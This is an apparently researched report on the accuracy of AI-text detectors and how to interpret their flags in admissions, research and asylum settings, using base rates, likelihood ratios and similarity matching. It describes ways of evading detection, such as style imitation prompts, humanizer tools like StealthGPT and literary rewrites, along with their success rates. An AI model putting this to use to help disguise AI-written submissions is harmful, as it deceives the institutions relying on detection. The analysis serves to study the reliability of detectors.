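The researchers summarized the officers' accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of AI essays caught against the share of human essays wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay gets a higher AI rating than a randomly chosen human essay, with ties counting as half. For example, if two human essays are rated 2 and 4 and two AI essays are rated 3 and 5, the AI essay has the higher rating in three of the four possible human-AI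 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The officers did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75). But GPTZero had labeled as human 32% of the essays that they rated as probably AI. If GPTZero's labels were right, an office that penalized applicants based on these ratings would make many mistakes.

GPTZero's labels served as the correct answers, so the experiment measured how often the officers agreed with GPTZero. An officer who correctly recognized a human essay that GPTZero had mislabeled would have lost points. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2, which lowers the overall score and is little evidence of how well the others could do.

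Commercial detectors score far higher on this measure. In the 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero's AUC ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 across genres and AI models, and Pangram's was never below 0.997. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee few mistakes at the threshold an institution uses, so a vendor that advertises only an AUC leaves out the error rates that matter to the person flagged. OriginalityAI's AUC was at least 0.98 on every genre of Claude Opus 4 text, yet it missed 37% of that model's passages at a threshold of 0.5. It gave many AI passages scores that were low but still slightly higher than those of human passages. On novels, the best threshold was 0.003.

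### AI text that detectors miss

In Epoch AI's test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a plain prompt and 297 imitations of real authors. No detector missed more than two of the plain-prompt passages. Of the imitations, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and OriginalityAI 53.

Most of the difficulty was in scientific writing:

| Style imitated | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | OriginalityAI missed |
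|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 and 12 of the 33 respectively. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few passages, but the pattern matters for research funders because a grant application is more like a scientific paper than a short story. Researchers can also easily take style samples from their own published work.

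Epoch AI counted a "mixed" label as a miss, since AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. None of the human passages in this test were labeled "mixed", though some of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT were.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found a similar weakness in an earlier version of GPTZero. When models imitated everyday authors, GPTZero often labeled less than 20% of the results as human, and the share never reached 55%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o but much higher for two Google models, especially when they imitated emails and news articles. The researchers suspect that the detector was better adapted to text from OpenAI's models. If so, two applicants who break the same rule could face very different risks of being flagged, depending on which chatbot they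 used.

Commercial "humanizers" rewrite AI text to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one of these, StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low. These results describe 2025 products, and both the detectors and the humanizers may have changed since.

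Simple changes to AI-written text have also defeated detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admissions essays and then asked it to rewrite them with "literary language". The detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%. In the Kazakh study, a detector missed every AI passage that researchers converted from the Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet. It caught 99% of them when the software converted the text back to Cyrillic before scoring.

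People who paste a chatbot's first answer are therefore much easier to catch than people who try to avoid detection. If an admissions office flags one applicant and clears another, the second may have given the chatbot better writing samples to imitate or paid for a humanizer.

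## AI-assisted writing: between human and machine authorship

Most tests of detectors compare text that a person wrote alone with text that AI generated from a prompt. Many real documents fall in between. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change the user's own text, for example by editing or translating it. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) warns experts on disputed authorship that it is increasingly difficult to assume one person wrote a document without a machine's help. A flag on such a document can be right about the wording and still mislead the person deciding what the writer did.

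### Four meanings of "AI-written"

An official who sees the label "AI-written" on someone's text could take it to mean any of four things:

- AI produced the words.
- AI reworded a person's draft.
- AI supplied the ideas, meaning the facts, arguments or story, whoever chose the final wording.
- The writer broke a rule.

A detector examines wording, so its result bears on the first two meanings, though it often can't tell them apart. The third depends on what happened before the text existed, and the fourth depends on what the institution's rules allow. Four cases show how the meanings come apart:

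| Case | Did AI produce the words? | Did AI reword a person's draft? | Did AI supply the ideas? | Did the writer break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asylum statement that a chatbot translated into English | Yes, the English ones | Yes, in another language | No, unless it added something | Only if the rules bar AI translation |
| An essay with AI grammar corrections | A few | Yes, lightly | No | Only if the rules bar AI correction |
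| A dictated account that a chatbot tidied | Many | Yes, a spoken one | No, unless it added something | Depends on the rules |
| A generated text that a person rewrote by hand | Fewer after each revision | No | Yes | Yes, if the rules require the person's own ideas |

An asylum applicant who writes a statement in Tigrinya and has a chatbot translate it chooses none of the English words, but the account is still the applicant's own. US asylum applications must be in English, so the applicant needs a human or machine translation. The officer has more reason to worry about accuracy than authorship. If the chatbot turned "they held me" into "they tortured me", the applicant's testimony at a hearing might seem to contradict the statement.

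The dictated account raises the same concern, and the applicant may have no written draft to compare with the result, though a recording of the dictation would help. In the last case, the person may have chosen almost every word of a story that a chatbot made up. A detector could easily flag the first three writers but not the fourth.

### What happened when AI polished human abstracts

Karr and colleagues also measured how often detectors flag human writing that AI has polished. They used their 642 scholarly abstracts from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract: one polished using only the abstract, one polished with the full article as background, and one written from scratch based on the article. The researchers ran every version through Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold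 of 0.5.

| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the article as background | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

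Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so Gemini's polishing almost certainly caused the flags on the polished versions. Whether those flags were mistakes depends on the institution's rules. Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts that Gemini had polished on their own. If an institution bans AI polishing, those 197 flags are correct and Pangram missed the other 109 abstracts. If it allows polishing but treats a flag as proof of misconduct, the 197 flags lead to wrong accusations and only the other 109 results are correct.

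Karr and colleagues therefore don't call these flags false positives, a term they reserve for flags on writing that AI has not changed. The software may have detected AI wording correctly in all 197 cases. The mistake would be to conclude that the author had done something forbidden.

In the study's summary, the researchers describe the polishing as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow, but they asked Gemini for more than grammar correction. They prompted it to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes, which they acknowledge in an appendix is closer to light rewriting. So the figures probably overstate the risk for someone who uses AI only to correct spelling.

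Even light polishing can cause human-written text to be flagged as AI-generated. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that OriginalityAI flagged 88% of human-written Arabic articles after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them. OriginalityAI's results changed much less when Claude Sonnet 4 did light polishing, so two writers who asked for similar help could get different results if they used different chatbots.

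A flag also did little to distinguish AI-polished text from fully AI-generated text. Pangram would flag about 80 of every 100 recent abstracts that AI had polished and 97 of every 100 that it had written from scratch. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly helped, lowering Pangram's flag rate for recent polished abstracts only from 85% to 80% and GPTZero's from 49% to 48%.

A threshold closer to 0 or 1 might work better than 0.5, depending on how much AI help is allowed. Thai and colleagues looked for the best threshold for an earlier version of Pangram under two rules. When any AI help counted as a violation, the best threshold was 0.001. When only fully AI-generated text counted, it was 0.998, and Pangram then classified 92% of texts correctly. An institution that leaves the threshold at 0.5 may therefore be enforcing a rule on AI use that it did not choose.

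Flag rates for recent original abstracts varied sharply by field. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones, while GPTZero flagged 15% and 1%. Neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–2015, so at least part of the gap probably comes from theologians using more AI, although Karr and colleagues treat it as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across subjects. The detectors may also be more sensitive to AI wording in theology, since Pangram flagged 92% of the recent theology abstracts that Gemini had polished on their own, compared with 74% of the chemistry ones.

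When a commercial humanizer disguised the AI-polished and AI-written versions, each detector missed at least 96% of them.

### What a "mixed" label covers

Some detectors, including GPTZero, label a text "mixed" if it is partly human and partly AI. But GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, as Isley and colleagues explain. An applicant who wrote a full draft and asked a chatbot to improve it could therefore get the same label as one who gave the chatbot only the essay question.

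Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In one, a person writes the first paragraph and AI writes the second, so each sentence has one author and software can look for the boundary. In the other, AI paraphrases a paragraph that a person wrote. Every sentence then contains the person's ideas, but much of the wording comes from AI, so no one can correctly mark each sentence as human or AI. A report that highlights particular sentences as "AI" is hard to interpret when the text has been paraphrased this way.

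Counting "mixed" labels as flags raises the false-positive rate, as it did in the admissions study, because lightly edited prose is very similar to unedited prose. Suppose a detector gives an essay a 45% probability of being human, 48% of being mixed and 7% of being AI. It will label the essay "mixed", although there is almost an even chance that the writer had no help. Only an office that counts "mixed" labels as flags will flag this writer.

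GPTZero is less reliable at identifying AI-edited text than AI-generated text. Thai and colleagues tested it on human, AI-edited and AI-generated documents. They scored each label with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of texts of that type that the software finds with the share of its labels that are correct. GPTZero scored 0.90 for generated text but only 0.51 for edited text. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, a competitor, but the gap between the two scores is large.

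### Detectors that estimate the amount of AI editing

Researchers have been trying to measure AI editing since at least 2023, when *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* proposed a "Polish Ratio" for how much ChatGPT had changed a human text. EditLens, a detector built by Thai and colleagues, scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). To create the training data, they had AI models edit human documents under a wide range of instructions, then used embeddings to measure how much each edited version differed from its original. They trained the network to predict this difference from the edited version alone, since institutions rarely have the original.

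The correct answers used in this training depended on a judgment about how much editing matters. In the version that uses cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), the researchers treated text with a distance of up to 0.03 as human and text with a distance of 0.15 or more as fully AI. They chose the lower threshold by inspecting examples. An institution with a stricter view of AI help might set both thresholds differently.

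EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of the test documents into human, edited and generated. Its average F1 across the three labels fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and to 0.85 on text from another AI model, neither of which was in its training data. The researchers also edited human-written texts with nine commands from Grammarly, a writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" the highest. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that AI added ideas, because a summary can consist entirely of the writer's own points.

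An outside test found that EditLens was better at distinguishing AI-edited text from human text than from fully AI-generated text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, and it caught 91% of AI-edited texts. Its AUC was 0.97 for separating edited from human text but 0.85 for separating edited from generated text. The editing instructions came from the EditLens researchers' own collection, which may have improved its results. A university that allows AI polishing but bans generation needs to separate edited from generated text, the weaker of the two results.

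Shan and colleagues also tested a simple classifier based on 14 measures of style, such as the variety of words and the length of sentences. It had the opposite strengths, scoring an AUC of 0.98 for separating edited from generated text and 0.80 for separating edited from human text. Generated text used a more varied vocabulary than human text, while editing changed that variety only slightly and mainly reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. Averaging the scores from the classifier and EditLens raised these AUCs to 0.99 and 0.94. Treating editing as a weaker form of generation may therefore ignore useful evidence.

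Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate two quantities that a single score combines. Scope, Q, is the share of words that AI affected, and intensity, M, is how much it changed those words on average. Their product is the overall amount of editing:

S = Q × M

An overall score of 0.20 can mean that AI lightly changed 80% of the words, with an intensity of 0.25, or that it completely replaced 20% of them, with an intensity of 1. In an asylum statement, the first could come from smoothing the language throughout, and the second from inserting a new paragraph about an arrest. An officer would want to know which happened, and MixDetect helps by estimating whether AI changed each word and how intensely. It doesn't assess whether an inserted paragraph is true.

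In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) present RACE, a detector that tries to identify who created a text separately from who edited it. It examines wording for signs of the editor and the way clauses connect for signs of the creator. They found, for example, that human texts more often attribute points to a source and AI texts more often elaborate on the previous point, and that these patterns largely survived editing. RACE sorts texts into human-written, AI-polished, AI-generated and "humanized" AI text, which has been edited to hide its origin.

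| Detector and test | Result |
|---|---|
| EditLens, developers' test with three labels | 90.2% of documents correct |
| EditLens, outside test by Shan and colleagues | Caught 91% of AI-edited texts, with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged |
| MixDetect, developers' test with three labels | Average F1 of 0.92, or 0.87 on emails |
| RACE, developers' test with four labels | Caught 84% of AI-polished, 74% of AI-generated and 75% of humanized texts, with a 1% false-positive rate for each label |

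RACE did much worse on kinds of writing it wasn't trained on. Its average detection rate across the four labels was 76% on scientific papers, 60% on essays, 44% on news and 31% on creative writing. Asylum narratives would also be new to it. Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's predictions without manual checks, and Bao and colleagues say their detector should not be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions.

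### Generated text that a person has rewritten

A writer who starts with AI text and rewrites it by hand gradually removes the evidence that detectors use. In an experiment reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited AI-written abstracts, and the detector Pangram stopped labeling 18% of them as AI. The figure was 23% when the authors knew that AI had written the abstract, but this difference could be due to chance. Heavier editing made the label more likely to change.

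Detectors of AI editing also tend to give AI text lower scores after people edit it. EditLens gave lower scores to 89% of AI texts after experts had edited them. MixDetect's scores fell for about two-thirds of the texts in a related test and for up to 97% in another. These drops are reasonable if the score measures AI wording, but an invented story is still invented after the person submitting it rewrites every sentence in their own words.

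Another approach is to look at what the person typed into the chatbot. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a score for how much of the final text's information came from the human input. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show that people can easily manipulate such a score. They also point out that a prompt someone composed looks the same as one pasted from an earlier chatbot conversation. Even better software therefore can't reliably determine what the person contributed from the prompt and the text alone. That also requires evidence of how the text was produced.

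### When the rules decide what a flag means

The admissions program that Isley and colleagues studied required applicants to complete their applications personally and in English. Applicants had to attest that they had not received prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the attestation also ruled out generative AI. Using AI to polish a text and using it to write the whole text both break this rule, so a correct flag is evidence of a violation in either case. However, an applicant who accepts a correction from Grammarly may not realize that the rule applies. Isley and colleagues note that few universities have formal guidelines on AI in applications.

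Rules for research papers can be more permissive. Li and colleagues cite the publication policy of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, and explain that such policies often let authors use AI to polish their writing without disclosing it. A detector could correctly find AI wording in a paper whose authors had followed the policy.

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asks authors to disclose certain uses of AI. In a statement written for its 2027 policy, Bao and colleagues report using generative AI for tasks including translation and editing their manuscript. They say they did not use it for other tasks that require disclosure, such as developing hypotheses or interpreting results. An AI-authorship flag on their paper would add nothing to this disclosure, and it couldn't show whether AI had helped with the hypotheses.

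The same AI-polished paragraph could therefore break the admissions program's rule, need no mention in one research paper and require disclosure in another. If a university has told students only that they must submit "their own work", even a perfectly accurate flag doesn't show whether polishing was allowed. Karr and colleagues point out that enforcing a policy that permits help with grammar but bans ghostwriting requires evidence of the writing process. They recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work.

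## Base rates: how likely a flagged person is to have done what the flag suggests

Even when the rules are clear, the chance that a flagged person broke them depends on the base rate as well as the detector's error rates. The base rate is the share of the screened group that did what the flag is meant to detect. If nobody in a class used AI, for example, every flag in that class is wrong, however good the detector is.

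### From error rates to a probability

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the 18th century, shows how to calculate it. Multiply the base rate by the detection rate to get the correct flags, multiply the rest of the group by the false-positive rate to get the wrong ones, and divide the correct flags by the total:

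PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, s is the share of AI users the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

GPTZero's false-positive rate per applicant in the admissions study was 0.8%. This example applies that rate to 10,000 applicants and assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI users. If 1% of the applicants used AI, the detector correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags about 79 of the 9,900 honest applicants, so 53% of its flags are right. If 56% used AI, as GPTZero's flags suggested for 2025, it correctly flags 5,040 people and wrongly flags about 35, so 99% of its flags are right.

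The last column below repeats the calculation with a false-positive rate of 12%, which is close to Pangram's rate for 2022 if "mixed" labels also count as flags.

| Share who used AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if f is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 80 | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 90 | 79 | 53% | 7% |
| 10% | 900 | 72 | 93% | 45% |
| 56% | 5,040 | 35 | 99% | 91% |

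Even a good detector can therefore be wrong in most of its flags when the base rate is low. About half the flags are wrong when the base rate is close to the false-positive rate. The share of correct flags varies more with the base rate when the detector is less accurate. In an example from *Who Wrote This?*, a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its flags are correct 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time when half are.

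By the same arithmetic, a flag is more likely to be correct where AI use is common. The objection that most flags must be wrong because most people are honest therefore fails for the 2025 applicants, unless the detector's false-positive rate has risen a great deal since it was measured on older essays.

But an honest applicant is no safer in the second group, where the chance of a false flag is still 0.8%. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on catching students who copy from AI assistants, points out that the base rate changes how to interpret a flag but doesn't affect the test's error rates. The 35 people wrongly flagged may also find it harder to get a hearing, because an office that knows 99% of its flags are right has less reason to listen to them.

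The base rate also has to describe the conduct that the institution forbids. Suppose a university allows AI polishing but bans AI generation. Of 10,000 essays, AI wrote 1,000, AI polished 4,000, and students wrote 5,000 alone. If GPTZero flags 84% of the AI-written essays and 38% of the polished ones, the rates that Karr and colleagues measured on older abstracts, and wrongly flags 0.8% of the unassisted essays, the university gets 840 correct flags and 1,560 wrong ones. Only 35% of the flags point to a violation, even though half the essays involved AI. That percentage would be higher if the polishing only corrected spelling.

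### Several essays from one person

Small error rates add up when a person submits several texts. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant with n essays has this chance of at least one false flag:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of human-written essays, a student who writes five essays without AI has a chance of 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%, of at least one false flag. Northern Illinois University gives the example of 2.235 million first-time US college students who each write ten essays. If they wrote all 22.35 million essays themselves, a 1% error rate would produce about 223,500 false flags.

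Errors may not be independent, because something in a person's style can trigger the detector every time. At the opposite extreme, the detector flags either all of an honest person's essays or none of them. Among 10,000 honest applicants with five essays each, the number of wrongly flagged essays is the same in both cases, but they fall on different people:

| Errors | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged | Flagged essays per flagged applicant |
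|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | About 100 | Nearly always one |
| Fully dependent | 100 | 20 | Five |

When false flags are dependent, they are concentrated on a few honest applicants, who then look much guiltier. A committee that assumed the errors were independent would put the chance of an honest applicant getting five false flags at 0.002⁵, or one in 31 trillion. If the errors are fully dependent, the chance is one in 500.

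Isley and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 1.4% of admissions essays as "AI" or "mixed" in 2020, before ChatGPT. If flags were independent across five essays, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one. The actual figure was 6.3%, so these errors were nearly independent. In 2025 Pangram flagged 34.5% of essays. Independence would predict at least one flag for 88% of applicants, but only 63% had one. Flagged applicants averaged 1.1 flagged essays in 2020 and 2.7 in 2025, which suggests that AI use recurs across an applicant's essays much more than the detector's mistakes do.

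That result may not hold for people who write differently from this program's applicants. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) derives a minimum error rate for groups that include people whose writing resembles AI output. Suppose a student's writing is within a total variation distance δ of the AI's. The detector's chance of flagging the two can then differ by at most δ. If the detector catches a share β of AI text, it must flag at least β − δ of this student's honest work. If a share q of students write this way, the average false-positive rate is at least

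q(β − δ)

The paper's example assumes that 10% of students (q) write within 0.05 (δ) of AI text and that the detector catches 80% of AI text (β). These values give a false accusation rate of 7.5%, or 750 among 10,000 students. The inequality is sound, but the inputs are assumptions. In the admissions study, GPTZero's error rate was at most 0.3% per essay. If it catches 90% of AI text, no more than about 0.4% of the applicants before ChatGPT can have written within 0.05 of AI text, compared with the 10% assumed in the example.

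The average rate is badly misleading for anyone who writes that way. The detector in the example flags 75% of such a student's honest essays and 80% of AI essays. If 10% of students use AI, a flag raises the probability that this student used AI from 10% to only 11%.

### A second detector

A second detector does little to confirm the first one's flag if both make the same mistakes. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most three of the same essays.

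Agreement between two detectors can be stronger evidence when they use different methods. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that two detectors both falsely flagged 5,278 human-written pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. The researchers did not count a commercial Pangram model as an independent reading because its errors were too closely tied to those of the open Pangram model. A professor who checks a student's essay with two products from one company has in effect run one test.

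### Five billion pairs

The base-rate problem is worse for similarity software because it compares every text with every other. A collection of n application statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 statements make about 5 billion. If two unrelated statements pass the threshold by chance only once in 100 million pairs, the software still flags about 50 false pairs, which could involve up to 100 people.

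Chance matches can occur even in a collection of ordinary size. GAO counted 108,152 asylum applications in fiscal 2014, including dependents, who normally rely on the main applicant's statement. Main applicants filed 205,385 applications directly with USCIS over the five years from 2010. Comparing each of those 205,385 applications with every other would involve about 21 billion pairs and produce about 211 chance matches. Doubling a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a threshold that worked in a pilot project can produce far more false matches once the agency adds its older files.

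The share of matches that are correct depends on how much copying there is. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 applicants each copied a different applicant's statement. If the software finds all 20 pairs along with 50 chance matches, 20 of its 70 matches are correct, or 29%. Each correct match also flags the person whose statement was copied, so only 20 of the 140 people flagged, or 14%, copied anything. If a preparer sold one story to 40 clients, their statements would form 780 matching pairs, far more than the 50 chance matches.

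Chance matches won't be spread evenly among applicants either. From 2010 to 2014, 26% of people who applied directly to USCIS came from China. In a collection of 100,000 applications with the same proportion, theirs would form about 338 million pairs. If similar experiences raised the probability of a chance match between any two of them to one in a million, this group alone would produce about 338 false matches. Shared templates, preparers and interpreters would add more innocent matches, which calculations of chance don't include.

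### Estimating how many people used AI

A flag rate is not a base rate, since it includes false flags and leaves out the AI users whom the detector missed. If F is the share flagged, both errors can be corrected:

π = (F − f) / (s − f)

For the 2025 applicants, the share flagged (F) is 56.1% and the false-positive rate (f) is 0.8%. The base rate is 62% if the detection rate is 90%, and 93% if the detection rate is 60%. Almost all strict flags are right anywhere in that range, so the uncertainty hardly matters for interpreting one.

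*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction. The researchers estimated detection rates from benchmark texts and false-positive rates partly from web pages that predate 2022, and they let the error rates vary with factors such as language. They estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The method requires texts of known origin, and an asylum agency has no comparable set of stories known to be true or false.

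Surveys can also supply a base rate, but the rate depends on what they ask. Kapoor, of UC Berkeley, describes a study by Igor Chirikov and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2026, of more than 95,000 students at 20 US research universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or roughly 6% of all respondents, had cheated with it. A university that treated the rate of AI use as the rate of cheating would overestimate cheating by a factor of about 11. The figures are also old, because the survey took place in spring 2024.

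People also hide cheating when asked directly. A list experiment estimates how many cheated without asking anyone to confess. Researchers ask one group how many of several harmless statements apply to them, and ask a second group the same question with a statement about cheating added to the list. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who cheated. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that they concealed AI cheating under direct questioning. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article, quotes what appear to be the study's figures: 9.6% admitted cheating when asked directly, while the list experiment produced an estimate of 23.7%. If a detector has a 12% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate, 44% of its flags are right when 9.6%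 of students cheat, and 70% are right when 23.7% do.

### Why the rate of fabricated asylum claims is unknown

The most widely quoted figure for asylum fraud comes from a 2009 internal assessment that the US government chose not to publish. The Washington Times (2014) reported its finding that at least 70% of applications "showed signs of fraud". Vaughan (2014) explains in *House Hearing on Asylum Reveals Rampant Fraud, More Abuse of Executive Discretion* that this 70% included both proven fraud and cases with strong indicators of fraud. Reviewers had confirmed the other 30% of the random sample as free of fraud.

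An indicator is a kind of flag, so counting every case that has one as fraud assumes that the indicators are never wrong. Even if the reviewers' confirmations were correct, the study would support only an upper limit of 70%. According to GAO, USCIS withheld the draft because of doubts about its method. In 2012 an outside contractor advised against releasing it, citing poor planning and other problems with the method.

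Officials told GAO in 2015 that asylum was harder to study than other immigration benefits, because claims rest largely on testimony and confidentiality rules apply. Applicants often flee without documents, and an investigator can't easily prove or disprove a beating in a police cell abroad. The immigration courts completed a fraud risk assessment in 2019, and USCIS completed one in 2021. GAO describes both as assessments of the likelihood and impact of particular risks, and gives no measured fraud rate from either.

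Records of past investigations don't establish how common asylum fraud is. In fiscal 2014, USCIS fraud officers opened 336 cases involving someone connected with an asylum application and found fraud in 210. That person could be an applicant, lawyer, preparer or interpreter, and the fraud could concern something other than asylum, such as a marriage. Officers also didn't open the cases at random. USCIS ended the asylum status of 374 people for fraud from 2010 to 2014, but that figure includes only the fraud it could prove, and the true total may be far higher.

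Past asylum decisions are no better as a measure of fraud. Officers in seven of eight asylum offices told GAO that they had granted asylum in cases where they suspected fraud. A denial doesn't mean that an applicant lied, either, and outcomes depend heavily on who decides. GAO found in 2008 that in 14 of 19 immigration courts, people who had first applied to the asylum agency were at least four times as likely to be granted asylum by the most generous judge as by the least generous.

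Using past flags to estimate the base rate adds another distortion. Suppose 5% of flagged statements and 5% of unflagged ones are false, and investigators can prove half of the false ones they examine. They examine every flagged case and one in ten of the others, so they will prove fraud in 2.5% of flagged cases and 0.25% of the rest. Fraud will appear ten times as common in flagged cases, although the flag has no connection with fraud. An agency could avoid this by investigating a random sample as thoroughly as the flagged cases and reporting unresolved cases separately.

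Without such a sample, an officer's assumption about the base rate can decide the case. If a tool flags 90% of fabricated statements and 10% of true ones, 16% of its flags are right when 2% of statements are fabricated, and 95% are right when 70% are fabricated.

### Judging a person by a group's rate

All these calculations use facts about other people to judge the person flagged, and it is disputed whether that is fair.

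Defenders of base rates can point out that a flag can't be interpreted without one. A professor who treats a flag as near-certain proof has assumed a high base rate, perhaps without noticing. Where cheating is rare, considering the group's rate protects honest students by showing that many flags are wrong. A critic who rejects all group statistics would have to reject the flag too, because its false-positive rate is also a group statistic.

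In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known counterexample. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, so any given spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in. That meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case, yet it seems wrong to hold a randomly chosen spectator liable. Similarly, if 62% of the 2025 applicants used AI, an admissions office could find any one of them "more likely than not" to have broken the rules without reading their application.

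The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person should be causally connected to what that person did. A correct AI flag meets this test because the AI's wording caused the flag, but evidence about other applicants' conduct does not. Defenders of statistical evidence can reply that evidence making misconduct 99% likely, whatever its source, leads to fewer wrongful findings than an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time.

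The objection is strongest when people did not choose to join the group. GPTZero's 2025 flag rates were 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. Correcting them with the same assumed error rates for both groups gives base rates of AI use of 77% and 42%. Using these separate base rates would make little difference for flagged applicants, since a flag would be right 99.7% of the time for international applicants and 98.8% for domestic ones. It would matter much more for unflagged applicants, because an international applicant would still have a 25% probability of having used AI, compared with 7% for a domestic one. Honest international applicants would remain under suspicion because of what others had done, and the office would gain almost no accuracy in the cases it flagged.

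It is also unclear which group's base rate to use. The same applicant may be international, young and a strong mathematician, and Isley and colleagues found that flag rates varied with nationality and age. An office could make an applicant look more or less suspicious by choosing a different comparison group.

Using a single base rate for everyone screened avoids most of these problems, since it treats all applicants alike and reviewers need it to interpret the flag. Separate rates by nationality are much harder to justify.

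Clients of a convicted asylum preparer are a more difficult case because they chose the preparer, who may have written their statements. That link bears more directly on their own files than a shared nationality does. But the share of these clients who filed false claims is unknown, even in the New York cases that GAO reviewed, so an officer has no reliable group rate to apply.

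## How much weight a flag can bear as evidence

A decision-maker who doesn't know the base rate can still ask how strongly a flag supports the suspicion. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the flag is if the suspicion is true than if it is false:

LR = Pr[flag | suspicion true] / Pr[flag | suspicion false] = s / f

Here, s is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A ratio above 1 supports the suspicion, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference.

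### From a ratio to a probability

In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. If it catches 90% of AI users, which is an assumption, the ratio is 0.90/0.008, or about 112. Bayes' theorem then becomes a single multiplication, with the base rate written as odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × LR

If 1% of applicants used AI, the odds that a given applicant did are 1 to 99 before the flag. Multiplying by the flag's likelihood ratio of 112 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, or a probability of 53%. Counting correct and wrong flags gives the same answer, but the ratio separates the strength of the flag from the starting suspicion, so a professor and a student who disagree about how common cheating is can still agree on how much the flag adds.

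The detector in this example clears 10% of AI users and 99.2% of honest applicants, so a clear result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1.

A flag's ratio is an average over all the scores above the threshold, and a borderline score is weaker evidence than the average. Suppose a detector scores 200 AI essays and 800 human ones:

| Score | AI essays | Human essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
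| Above 0.9 | 130 (65%) | 4 (0.5%) | 130 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 (20%) | 12 (1.5%) | 13 |
| Any score above 0.5 | 170 (85%) | 16 (2%) | 42.5 |

A student whose essay scored 0.6 would be right to object if the university relied on the ratio of 42.5.

No finite test can show that a detector's ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate is infinite, even if the test finds no false positives. Epoch AI's test found none, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 3% if each of the 99 authors counts only once. With a 90% detection rate, the ratio could therefore be as low as 150 or 30, respectively.

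### Three standards of proof

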